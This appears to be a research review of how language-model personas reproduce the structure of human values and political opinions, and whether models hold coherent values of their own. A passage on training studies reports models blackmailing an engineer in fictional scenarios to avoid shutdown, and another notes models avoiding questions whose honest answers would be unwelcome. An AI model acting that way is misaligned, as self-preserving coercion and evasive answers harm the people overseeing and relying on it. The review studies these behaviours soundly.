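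| | FullRespondent-LLM | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

The method improved the links between answers without reducing accuracy on single questions. The error on combinations fell by 77% in new countries, but by only 26% when both the countries and the questions were new. Two samples of real people would differ by less than 0.001 on combinations and 0.007 on alpha, so the method could still improve.

Most of the gain came from training on complete questionnaires. On new questions, the questionnaire model's candidates had an alpha error of 0.076 before reweighting. Reweighting left that almost unchanged but lowered the error on combinations from 0.028 to 0.022. The method also worked with a much smaller training set of 1,000 people, where its alpha error on new questions was 0.066, compared with 0.406 for single-question training.

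These tests covered only combinations of two or three questions about the same value. They show that a simulated person who considers tradition important in one answer tends to do so in another. They don't show whether that person cares less about self-direction, as Schwartz's circle predicts, or how well the method links opinions on unrelated subjects, where ordinary personas do worst.

### Interviews with real people

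If thin descriptions force a model to guess, giving it more information about each person might help. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for interviews of about two hours with an AI interviewer. The participants also answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, then repeated the surveys two weeks later. In the 2026 version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant from the interview transcript and their survey answers, excluding the answers it has to predict.

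Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers to the target questions, once with only demographics and politics as background and once with the interviews and surveys.

| | Opus 5.5, demographics and politics | Opus 5.5, interviews and surveys | Fine-tuned, demographics and politics | Fine-tuned, interviews and surveys | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
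| First-component share | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average correlation with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Answers predicted correctly | 60.4% | 72.8% | 62.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |

The last figure for people shows how often they repeated their own answers two weeks later.

Interviews and surveys closed about 60% of the gap in all three measures of structure. Noise can't explain the improvement, because Opus 5.5 gave almost identical answers when Park and colleagues ran it twice. Its average correlation was still 1.75 times the human average (0.21 versus 0.12), though part of this excess reflects random error in the human answers. People's two sets of answers to questions with ordered answers correlated at about 0.76, so without that error their average correlation would be roughly 0.16 (0.12 / 0.76), which is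 closer to the simulation's.

Fine-tuning on demographics and politics alone lowered the average correlation as much as the interviews and surveys did, but it hardly improved accuracy or the spread of answers, because the model mostly learned the typical answer to each question. So a more human level of correlation is not enough to show that the simulated people are realistic.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the company whose simulated responses Gallup is checking, although they collected the data before it existed.

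### Why more information doesn't always help

Ahn and colleagues are much less optimistic about rich personas. They subtracted the average answer to each question, then measured how much of the individual differences GPT-4.1 could explain across 18 studies. It explained 0.1% with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. Changing the prompt or the model didn't raise the 4.4% figure.

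Fine-tuning raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% to 93% of the human level, but it made the model worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from the average on a particular question. Its predictions explained 4.3% of this variation before fine-tuning and 1.7% after.

These results seem to conflict with those of Park and colleagues, whose model predicted 72.8% of answers correctly from a combined prompt, compared with 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. The most likely explanation is that Park and colleagues gave their model more relevant information. It received answers to other questions from the same survey, and interviews that stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues' models used records of personality, cognitive tests and economic preferences, which often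 had little bearing on the target question. The two studies also used different models and measures of success, so relevance may not fully explain the difference.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested relevance more directly by having four models predict real people's answers to personality questionnaires from different amounts of information. A small set of facts related to the Big Five traits worked almost as well as everything known about the person, and much better than demographics.

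Zhang and Ma also compared the networks of correlations between the questions. With one questionnaire, the digital twins' answers often formed the same five groups as people's, one for each trait, but sometimes only after Zhang and Ma had dropped questions that ended up in the wrong group. The strength of each question's connection to its group never fully matched the human pattern. More than half of the questions differed significantly, often because the twins' connections were stronger than people's. With the other questionnaire, fewer than half differed, but even the human answers didn't separate cleanly into five traits.

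Zhang and Ma then tried correcting the twins' answers with data from some of the real participants. Making the distribution of answers match the human one worsened the predictions for individuals. A regression that learned how the twins' answers differed from people's was better at recovering how personality relates to other traits, but it couldn't restore the differences between people that the twins' answers lacked.

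### What each method needs

| Method | Human data needed | Can it answer questions nobody has been asked? |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, instructions or life stories | None beyond the descriptions | Yes, but with the faults described above |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | Totals for each question, preferably by party | Only without calibration |
| FullRespondent-LLM | Complete questionnaires from other people, possibly on other questions or in other countries | Yes |
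| Interview-based agents | An interview, and ideally survey answers, from each person simulated | Yes |
| Gaussian copula | Complete questionnaires with the same questions | No |

Published polls often include totals by party, which makes Latent-Predisposition Personas the cheapest option that improves the structure. Interviews cost far more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, while simulating that person's answers to 244 questions cost about $2. The expense makes more sense if researchers question the same simulated people many times. Interviews may not need to last the full two hours. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy with interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

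### When is a statistical model enough?

A researcher who already has complete questionnaires with the right questions has little reason to use a language model to reproduce them. A copula will reproduce both the totals and the correlations, and drawing real respondents at random will also preserve patterns that correlations miss. For totals alone, a recent public survey may be better than a simulation. In Park and colleagues' study, the 2022 General Social Survey came closer to the participants' distributions of answers than any of the prompted simulations did.

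Statistical models are also competitive at predicting individuals' answers. Park and colleagues trained boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, on participants' other survey answers and demographics. The trees predicted 72.6% of answers correctly, about the same as Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys, but this required training on about 840 other people's answers to each target question. With 200 people, accuracy fell to 69.8%, and with 25 it fell to 57.6%, which is lower than the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer.

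With only party totals, the choice is less clear. A program that drew every answer independently from those totals had a correlation error of 1.97 on Bang and colleagues' policy survey. This was lower than the error for ordinary Qwen personas that answered as consistently as people (2.24 to 2.54), but higher than the error for Latent-Predisposition Personas. A fairer comparison would give the program the same stable departures by subject, which don't require a language model. Bang and colleagues came close to this by leaving the departures out of the prompt and using them to adjust the models' answer probabilities numerically. At 90% of human reliability, the error on Qwen was 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65. On Gemma it was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method, so including the description in the prompt mattered a great deal for that model.

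Language models have the clearest advantage on questions that nobody has answered yet. Copulas and decision trees need human answers to a new question before they can model it, whereas FullRespondent-LLM and interview-based agents can use its wording. But the researcher then has no human answers to check the results against.

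## What happens to a persona's other values when one is set?

Setting one of a persona's values usually changes its other values too, mostly in the directions psychologists expect. There is much less evidence that they change by the right amount. Personas with a stated political position vary far less than people do. When developers change a model's values by training it or altering its internal activity, the effect on other values depends heavily on the method.

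### Stressing one value in the prompt

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) ran the first detailed test. They gave six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after those close to them. There are three descriptions for each of 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's circle. The model rated how much it resembled each person from 1 to 6. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times for each kind of prompt, answering all 57 items in one session each time.

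The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Rozen and colleagues mapped the values for both people and models as Schwartz had, with highly correlated values close together. They then rotated each model's map to line up with the human one and measured the remaining misfit, where 0 is a perfect match. If they scaled the measure in the usual way, 19 values scattered at random would score about 0.9. The table covers all six models at two temperatures.

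| Prompt | What it added to the instructions | Range of misfit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 | 0.69 |
| Demographic | A random age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 | 0.42 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 | 0.38 |
| Invented persona | Two or three sentences written by the model | 0.22–0.58 | 0.35 |
| Stressed value | A phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws" | 0.10–0.23 | 0.14 |

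With plain prompts, the models didn't answer like a human population. They either gave nearly the same answers every time or contradicted themselves on questions about the same value. Yet for many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of values by importance correlated with the human ranking at more than 0.8. As in the survey experiments, a model could match how important people consider each value on average without capturing how the values relate to one another.

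When the prompt stressed one value, the models also changed their answers about the other 18. The stressed value got the highest average score, its neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and values on the far side scored lowest. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the scores rose and fell around the circle roughly like a sine wave:

score of value B when the prompt stresses value A = average + *c* × cos(angle between A and B)

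This curve is enough to produce the circular map. If the prompts stress all 19 values equally often and the scores follow the curve exactly, the correlation between any two values across runs equals the cosine of the angle between them. That is 0.95 for neighbours, about 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −0.99 for opposites.

Human correlations can't be that strong, because random error in scores based on three questions would weaken them. The models' correlations were presumably weaker than this too, since their answers didn't follow the curve exactly. But the misfit score compares only the shapes of the maps, so a model that arranged the values in the right circle could still score well even if its correlations were far too strong.

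Later tests also found that changing one value shifts others. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o towards power raised its score for achievement, a neighbouring value, by 0.49 and lowered its score for universalism by 1.10. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that when a prompt asks for two opposed values at once, models tend to favour one over the other. That makes it hard to create a persona who cares strongly about both tradition and independence, although such people exist.

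### Knowledge of people or of words?

A model could produce the sine wave without any information about how people differ. Rozen and colleagues took the phrases in their prompts from a second questionnaire about the same 19 values. A prompt about protecting nature from pollution is close in meaning to the questions about nature, fairly close to those about equality, and far from those about wealth and power. A model could get much of the pattern right just by giving higher ratings to descriptions closer in meaning to the prompt.

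The prompts also covered the circle of values far more evenly than people do. Few people put power first, but a set of prompts that stresses each value in turn includes as many personas focused on power as on caring for others. This even coverage helps produce a neat circle, so a good fit doesn't show that the model could generate a realistic population.

The results from prompts that mentioned no values partly answer this objection. When the prompt gave only a name, the two Gemma 2 models had misfits of 0.12 to 0.23, about as low as when it stressed a value. With random demographic details, Gemma 2 27B scored 0.15, slightly better than its 0.17 with a stressed value at the same temperature. These models must have linked the values without a phrase to compare them with. However, they answered everything in one session, so they could have compared each question with their earlier answers.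 Gemini Pro had much higher misfits with names, at 0.57 and 0.71.

Similar meanings also link people's answers, since people who agree with one statement about nature tend to agree with another. To test whether a model captures more than this, researchers need links that the wording doesn't reveal. Ma and Powell's results suggest that GPT-4o captures many such links between American attitudes.

In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas, from "lawyer" to Fidel Castro, and measured seven attitudes, including altruism, empathy, traditionalism and racist beliefs. They compared how these attitudes correlated across personas with how they correlated across 184 people who had answered the same questionnaires. In every model except the weakest, the personas' correlations resembled the human ones more than random answers would. For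 example, more altruistic personas tended to have less racist beliefs, as more altruistic people did.

The personas and the people also rated how offensive tweets were. People with more racist beliefs tended to find tweets about Black people less offensive, but tweets written in African-American English more offensive. The personas generally treated the two kinds of tweet alike, and only Gemma 7B's reproduced the human pattern. So most of these models reproduced the attitudes that accompany racist beliefs, but not how such beliefs affect people's reactions to a dialect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

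### Setting a political position

A person's position on the left–right scale is another single fact that should affect many of their opinions. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, 2026) tested this with real choices between pairs of policy proposals, 20 from each of 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil. Open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families then chose between the same pairs. Each prompt gave one pair of proposals and the person's age, sex and numerical position on the left–right scale.

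To compare the simulated and real publics, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia placed people and proposals on a two-dimensional map that predicted which proposals each person would choose. The variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4–10.5% of the real people's, which makes their standard deviation about 6–32% as large. The simulated public was less varied than the human one in all 30 refits of the map from different starting points.

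The political position was nevertheless easy to predict from the models' choices. Using those choices and basic personal details, a classifier correctly placed Qwen3-32B's Chilean personas on the left or the right 92.5% of the time. Its accuracy for the real Chileans was 67.4%, and always guessing the larger group would have been right 57.3% of the time. When the prompt left out the political position, accuracy fell below that baseline, so the models weren't inferring politics from age and sex.

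That 92.5% hides a serious error. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia separately measured how strongly each proposal divided the left from the right. Across the Chilean proposals, the divisions among Qwen3-32B's personas correlated at −0.44 with those among real people. The model gave its left-wing and right-wing personas clearly different sets of policies, but largely the wrong way round.

The prompt had given a number without explaining the scale. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia added a line defining the lowest number as extreme left and the highest as extreme right. The table shows the effect on Qwen3-32B. The first two rows average over both orders of the proposals, and the last two use the original order.

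| | Chile | France | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that changed | 28.1% | 20.5% | 22.4% |
| Gain in agreement with the matched person | 4.2 points | 3.1 points | 3.7 points |
| Correlation with human left–right divisions | −0.44 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.77 |
| Variance as a share of the human level | 6.2% → 1.6% | 10.3% → 28.1% | 3.1% → 18.5% |

The labels made the political divisions much more human-like but barely improved the match with individuals. Even that small improvement is doubtful in France and Brazil. The records from those countries list the person's chosen proposal first, so a model that leans towards the first option looks more accurate than it is. The labels raised agreement by 12 to 13 points in that order but lowered it by about 6 when the order was reversed. The gains in variance didn't hold up in the reversed order either, where the figures were only 8.7%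 for France and 3.2% for Brazil.

The labels corrected the direction of the divisions, but the divisions were still too large. In Chile, they were about 2.7 times as large as those among real people. So the simulated public had a narrower range of views overall than the real one, but was more sharply divided over particular proposals.

Some narrowness is inevitable when a prompt contains only three facts, but the models also made poor use of those facts. In the main Chilean tests, they chose the same proposal as the matched person 51–57% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a held-out set of the Chileans' choices, always picking the more popular proposal was right 68% of the time. Including the person's political position slightly lowered agreement in all six comparisons that tested it.

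### Labels and themes in persona descriptions

A political label can also give a persona positions that the prompt's writer didn't intend. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass Test as 200,000 invented personas. The test uses 62 statements to place people on two scales, economic left to right and socially libertarian to authoritarian. The models then took the test again with either "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each persona.

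The first label moved every model in the intended direction on both scales. The second label made every model more libertarian on social questions but moved three of the four small models right on economics. Qwen2.5-7B moved 2.83 points right on a scale from −10 to 10, further than the 1.59 points it moved under the "right" label. The three large models moved left as intended, by 0.9 to 1.8 points.

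Bernardelle and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possibility is that "libertarian" usually goes with free-market economics in American politics, and the small models followed that association instead of the word "left". If so, they had learned which opinions usually go together but applied that pattern to a persona it didn't fit.

Descriptions without an added label also shifted groups of opinions. Business-related personas tended to be further right on economics than a model's average persona, and history-related ones further left. Most of the difference came from a limited set of statements. For example, the history personas agreed more with statements in favour of regulating companies and against treating drinking water as a commodity. Some of the descriptions were openly political, such as one of a socialist historian, so the subject itself may not have caused the whole shift.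 Real business owners may well be further right than historians, but Bernardelle and colleagues had no human answers for comparison either, so they couldn't check whether the models exaggerated the gap.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Developers can also set a value without mentioning it in the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. One method averages these numbers over answers that express a value, subtracts the average for neutral answers, and adds the difference to the model's numbers while it writes. This difference is called a steering vector, or a persona vector when it represents a character trait. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used such vectors to monitor and control models' traits.

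In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering one value has sensible effects on the others. They used seven methods to build vectors for 20 values. Four derive the vector from differences in activity, as described above. The other three adjust the vector so that the model favours answers that express the value, regardless of how the model represents that value internally.

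Both kinds of method promoted the intended value about equally well. Steering towards a value with the first kind also tended to help its neighbours on Schwartz's circle and hurt its opposites, whereas the second kind's effects on other values had almost no relation to the circle. A developer who tested only the intended value wouldn't notice this difference.

The vectors showed the same split. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the similarities between vectors from the first four methods correlated with those predicted by the circle at 0.27 to 0.51. For the other three methods, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.12, which could easily be due to chance. In the post-trained version, the correlations for the first four methods fell to between 0.20 and 0.33. This drop matters because Abootorabi and colleagues report the effects on other values only for base models, while most people use post-trained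 ones.

Abootorabi and colleagues also compared models with an idealised theory in which all 20 values are equally spaced, not with people's answers. Before measuring the effects, they subtracted each vector's average effect and how easily each value generally moved, so a vector that raised every value would still do well if it raised neighbours more than opposites. The method tests whether the side effects have the right pattern, but it can't tell us if they are too large or too small.

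### Changing values through training

Training on a narrow set of preferences can change much wider values, and earlier training can determine which ones. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Before that, one copy had trained on documents attributing these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents attributing them to a fondness for American things.

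After training, the first model also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Training on the documents alone, without the cheese preferences, had a weaker effect. The cheese preferences therefore helped spread a wider value, but which value spread depended on the explanation the model had learned. When a developer trains a model to express one preference without an explanation, the model's existing associations presumably determine which other values change.

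Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how far training in good conduct carries over. Its main test put models in fictional situations where they could achieve a goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI refused to do this reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

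Training on situations so close to the test did little to improve the model's conduct elsewhere, as measured by a broader automated audit. Examples in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked just as well on the original test with far less text, and the model trained on them also did best on the audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) combined with stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

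These results suggest that values spread further when training includes the reasons for them, but they don't show that values spread reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of the fictional scenarios when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Values that a developer trains into an assistant may therefore weaken when the same model plays someone else.

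These training studies all measured whether the model behaved well or followed the intended value, but none measured whether its other values changed in the way that values differ between people.

### Checking the other values

The most useful test of a persona is to set one value, measure the others, and compare them with the answers of real people who hold the set value equally strongly. None of these studies did exactly this, but surveys such as the European Social Survey already contain the data on real people.

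The comparison needs two figures. Suppose two values have a correlation of *r* across people, and measure both in standard deviations from the human average. If the relation is roughly a straight line, then among people who share a given score on the first value:

average score on the second value = *r* × score on the first

spread of the second value = √(1 − *r*²)

Suppose tradition and security scores correlate at 0.3 among people, and a developer sets some personas' tradition scores two standard deviations above average. People with that tradition score would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean on security. If the personas average 1.5, setting tradition has shifted security two and a half times as much as it should. The people's security scores would still be spread 95% as widely as the whole population's. If 50 personas with the same tradition score give nearly the same answers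 about security, they are too uniform, even if their average is right.

The personas in Suchecki and Florès's study relied too heavily on personal values and varied too little, so many personas would probably have both problems.

A good version of the test would follow a few rules:

- **Measure the value that was set.** A prompt that says "values tradition" may produce a score that almost no real person has, and the other values should then be extreme too.
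- **Include unrelated subjects.** Questions that resemble the prompt mostly test the model's grasp of word meanings.
- **Use people from the right country.** Political packages differ too much for Americans to serve as the benchmark everywhere.
- **Vary the format.** In Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's main tests, swapping the order of two proposals changed 12–31% of the models' choices, so a single format can create or hide a side effect.

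If the value came from training instead of a prompt, the developer should also repeat the test with the model playing differently named characters.

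## Does a model have a coherent set of values of its own?

Current models have fairly stable preferences that mostly fit a single ranking, and more capable models' preferences tend to be more stable and fit a ranking more closely. It is less clear that models' opinions on different subjects fit together, and coherence in multiple-choice answers doesn't always carry over to what models write or do.

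### One model is one respondent

Since a single respondent's answers can't be correlated, researchers have used four substitutes for constraint when a model answers for itself:

- **Stability.** The model gives the same answer when the question is reworded or repeated.
- **Agreement between related answers.** Its answers on one subject, or across subjects, point the same way.
- **Orderly preferences.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
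- **Co-variation across models.** Each model counts as one respondent, and researchers check whether models that differ on one question also differ on others.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it answers yes to every question, its answers are perfectly stable, but it agrees with both a statement and its opposite. If it ranks a carbon tax first among all policies and a ban on coal last, its preferences are orderly, but the combination is odd because both policies aim to cut carbon emissions.

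### Political leanings without a worldview

The distinction between political bias and a political worldview comes from Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They took 239 policy statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They made reworded, negated and opposite versions of each statement, swapped the order of the answer options, and sampled 30 answers to every prompt. For comparison, six students answered the different versions of 50 statements.

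The table uses Cohen's kappa to show how well answers to the original and altered statements agreed. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean that answers tended to reverse, as they should when the alteration reverses the statement's meaning.

| Change to the statement | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
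| Negated | −0.30 | −0.36 | −0.69 |
| Replaced with its opposite | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.65 |

Llama 2 70B was as consistent as the students when statements were reworded, but it often failed to reverse its answer when a statement was reversed. Part of that gap could come from how often each respondent agreed with the original statements. Someone who reverses every answer scores −1 if they agreed with half the original statements, but only −0.47 if they agreed with 80% of them.

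Ceron and colleagues then looked only at answers that passed every test. The larger models supported a bigger welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection, which are mostly left-wing positions in Europe. But they supported law-and-order policies, usually associated with the right, and took no clear side on migration. Ceron and colleagues concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview.

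That standard is demanding, because politicians put party programmes together as packages, and the candidates Converse studied were much more consistent than the voters. Plenty of voters want both generous welfare and tough policing, so a model with this mix may still resemble a person even though it doesn't resemble a party.

### Compared with voters, legislators and judges

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, directly with people. The models answered 46 survey questions as a US voter, voted on 1,221 bills as a member of Congress, and ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as a justice. The prompts didn't specify a party or any other trait.

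To measure inconsistency on the survey, Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then took the variance of each respondent's scores. If a share *p* of the answers are conservative,

variance = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

The variance is 0 when every answer is on the same side and 1 when the answers split evenly. For bills and cases, legislators and justices were scored on how often they voted with their own side, and models were scored on which party's majority they matched. The last column gives each variance as the share of answers on the more common side.

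| Respondents | Variance | Share on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter, survey | 0.79 | 73% |
| Strong partisans, survey | 0.61 | 81% |
| Models, survey | 0.60 | 82% |
| Members of Congress, bills | 0.19 | 95% |
| Models, bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Justices, cases | 0.30 | 92% |
| Models, cases | 0.99 | 55% |

On the survey, models were as consistent as strong partisans, though their views still varied by subject. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing, which is similar to the mix Ceron and colleagues found. About half of the models' positions on particular issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. These results fit poorly with Aldahoul and colleagues' description of models as moderate overall because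 strong positions on each side cancel out.

The models looked far less consistent on court cases, where they matched each party's appointees about equally often. This is weak evidence of incoherent values because, as Aldahoul and colleagues point out, the text of a bill or case rarely shows which side is conservative. Legislators also know how their party wants them to vote, which the models weren't told.

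The models' survey answers were reasonably stable. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction or stopped asking the models to answer as a voter, the new answers agreed with the originals at a kappa of about 0.7. Several models refused to take sides when asked to answer as an AI, but those that still answered most of the questions had an average kappa above 0.6.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more sceptical of such surveys. *Randomness, Not Representation* examines tests of how closely models match particular cultures. These tests rely on the assumptions that a match is a stable property of the model rather than a product of the test's design, and that a model that matches a culture on a few issues is likely to match it on others. The researchers found significant limitations in these tests and called for systematic checks of robustness.

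### Consistency within a topic

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) makes the best-known case that models give stable answers. Moore and colleagues used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages, and measured how much a model's answers changed across rewordings of a question, related questions on a topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended formats. Large models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more consistent.

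Llama 3 answered related questions about controversial American topics more consistently than people did. On a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.46, its inconsistency averaged 0.19, compared with 0.29 for people. Like people's, its inconsistency varied by topic, from 0 on women's rights to about 0.4 on euthanasia. Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, because someone can think euthanasia is wrong but that it should be legal.

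The comparison with people favours the models, however, because Moore and colleagues recorded the probability a model gave each answer, but only the answer each person chose. A model that gives yes a 50% chance on every question about euthanasia scores 0, which is perfect consistency. An equally undecided person has to pick an answer each time, and gets a poor score if the picks differ.

The base version of Llama 3 scored 0.12, surprisingly better than the post-trained version, and was about equally consistent on every topic. Yet Ceron and colleagues couldn't get any reliable answers from base models, and those that Aldahoul and colleagues tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. A base model that hedges on everything would produce all three results, so hedging may also explain why the base version of Llama 3 scored better.

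Moore and colleagues' findings are compatible with Ceron and colleagues' conclusion about worldviews. A model can take a consistent position on policing and a consistent position on welfare without the two belonging to the same political worldview.

### Ranking possible worlds

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have orderly preferences. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

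They then looked for a utility function, a set of numbers that explains the choices. In their version, the utility of each outcome *x* varies around an average μ(*x*) with variance σ²(*x*), and

chance of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. For example, if two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices that weren't used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences.

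The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The more capable models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability, as a consistent decision-maker would.

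These results are strong evidence that a model's preferences are ordered, but they provide little evidence about constraint. A program that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound would never produce a cycle either. The fitted rankings can also contradict a model's stated principles. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference when asked directly. Mazeika has since said that letting models reason before choosing brings these exchange rates much closer to one for one.

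### Do the rankings affect what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are more than a few paintings to choose from, but the ranking still doesn't explain many of the answers.

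*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports a harder test. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of new choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prompts.

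| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking isn't evidence of a motive. But a professional might work equally hard whichever charity benefits, so the result doesn't show that the ranking is meaningless. The last row suggests that some values affect the work, at least when an outcome is plainly harmful.

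In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked, so that the choice had a consequence. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. All 20 tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The pooled estimate implies that they would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models also had similar preferences among types of question, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models.

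Preferences can be even more consistent when the options are simple. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk, and their choices were perfectly or almost perfectly consistent. But Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study of models' actual choices that found only moderate coherence, so the result isn't settled even for recent models.

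### How models differ from each other

With enough models, researchers can calculate correlations across models much as they would across people. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and well-being. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. If the questionnaires were unrelated, a single dimension would explain about 8% by chance.

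The dimension doesn't match any human trait that the questionnaires were meant to measure, although it looks like a tightly organised set of traits. It partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings, bodily sensations and other experiences. When Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other on many of the questions. A score based on those questions correlated at 0.86 with the original dimension. The dimension also partly reflects how much a model avoids giving the socially desirable answer.

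A questionnaire measures the same thing in people and models only if a given score means the same thing in both. Suppose an empathy questionnaire includes the question "Do you feel upset when you see someone suffering?" A person who says no probably has little empathy. A model may say no because post-training taught it not to claim feelings, even if it treats distressed users with great care. Two models that behave equally kindly could therefore get very different scores. In Plisiecki and colleagues' data, scores on a standard empathy questionnaire had an absolute correlation of 0.95 with the shared dimension, so they mostly reflect where a model falls on that dimension.

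The explanation is incomplete. Human raters scored the questions on six properties, including how much a question concerns inner life and how desirable agreeing with it would seem. Together, the properties accounted for only 22% of the variation in how strongly questions were tied to the dimension. The problem may be smaller for political questions, since a model can support a petrol tax without claiming to have feelings. The 50 models also aren't independent respondents, because many come from the same few companies.

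One response is to derive categories of values from models' own writing instead of using human categories. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used other language models to identify the values expressed in text that models had written, then measured those values in the answers of 33 models. The values grouped into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Ye and colleagues report that these factors fit new data and predict the safety of a model's answers better than Schwartz's values do.

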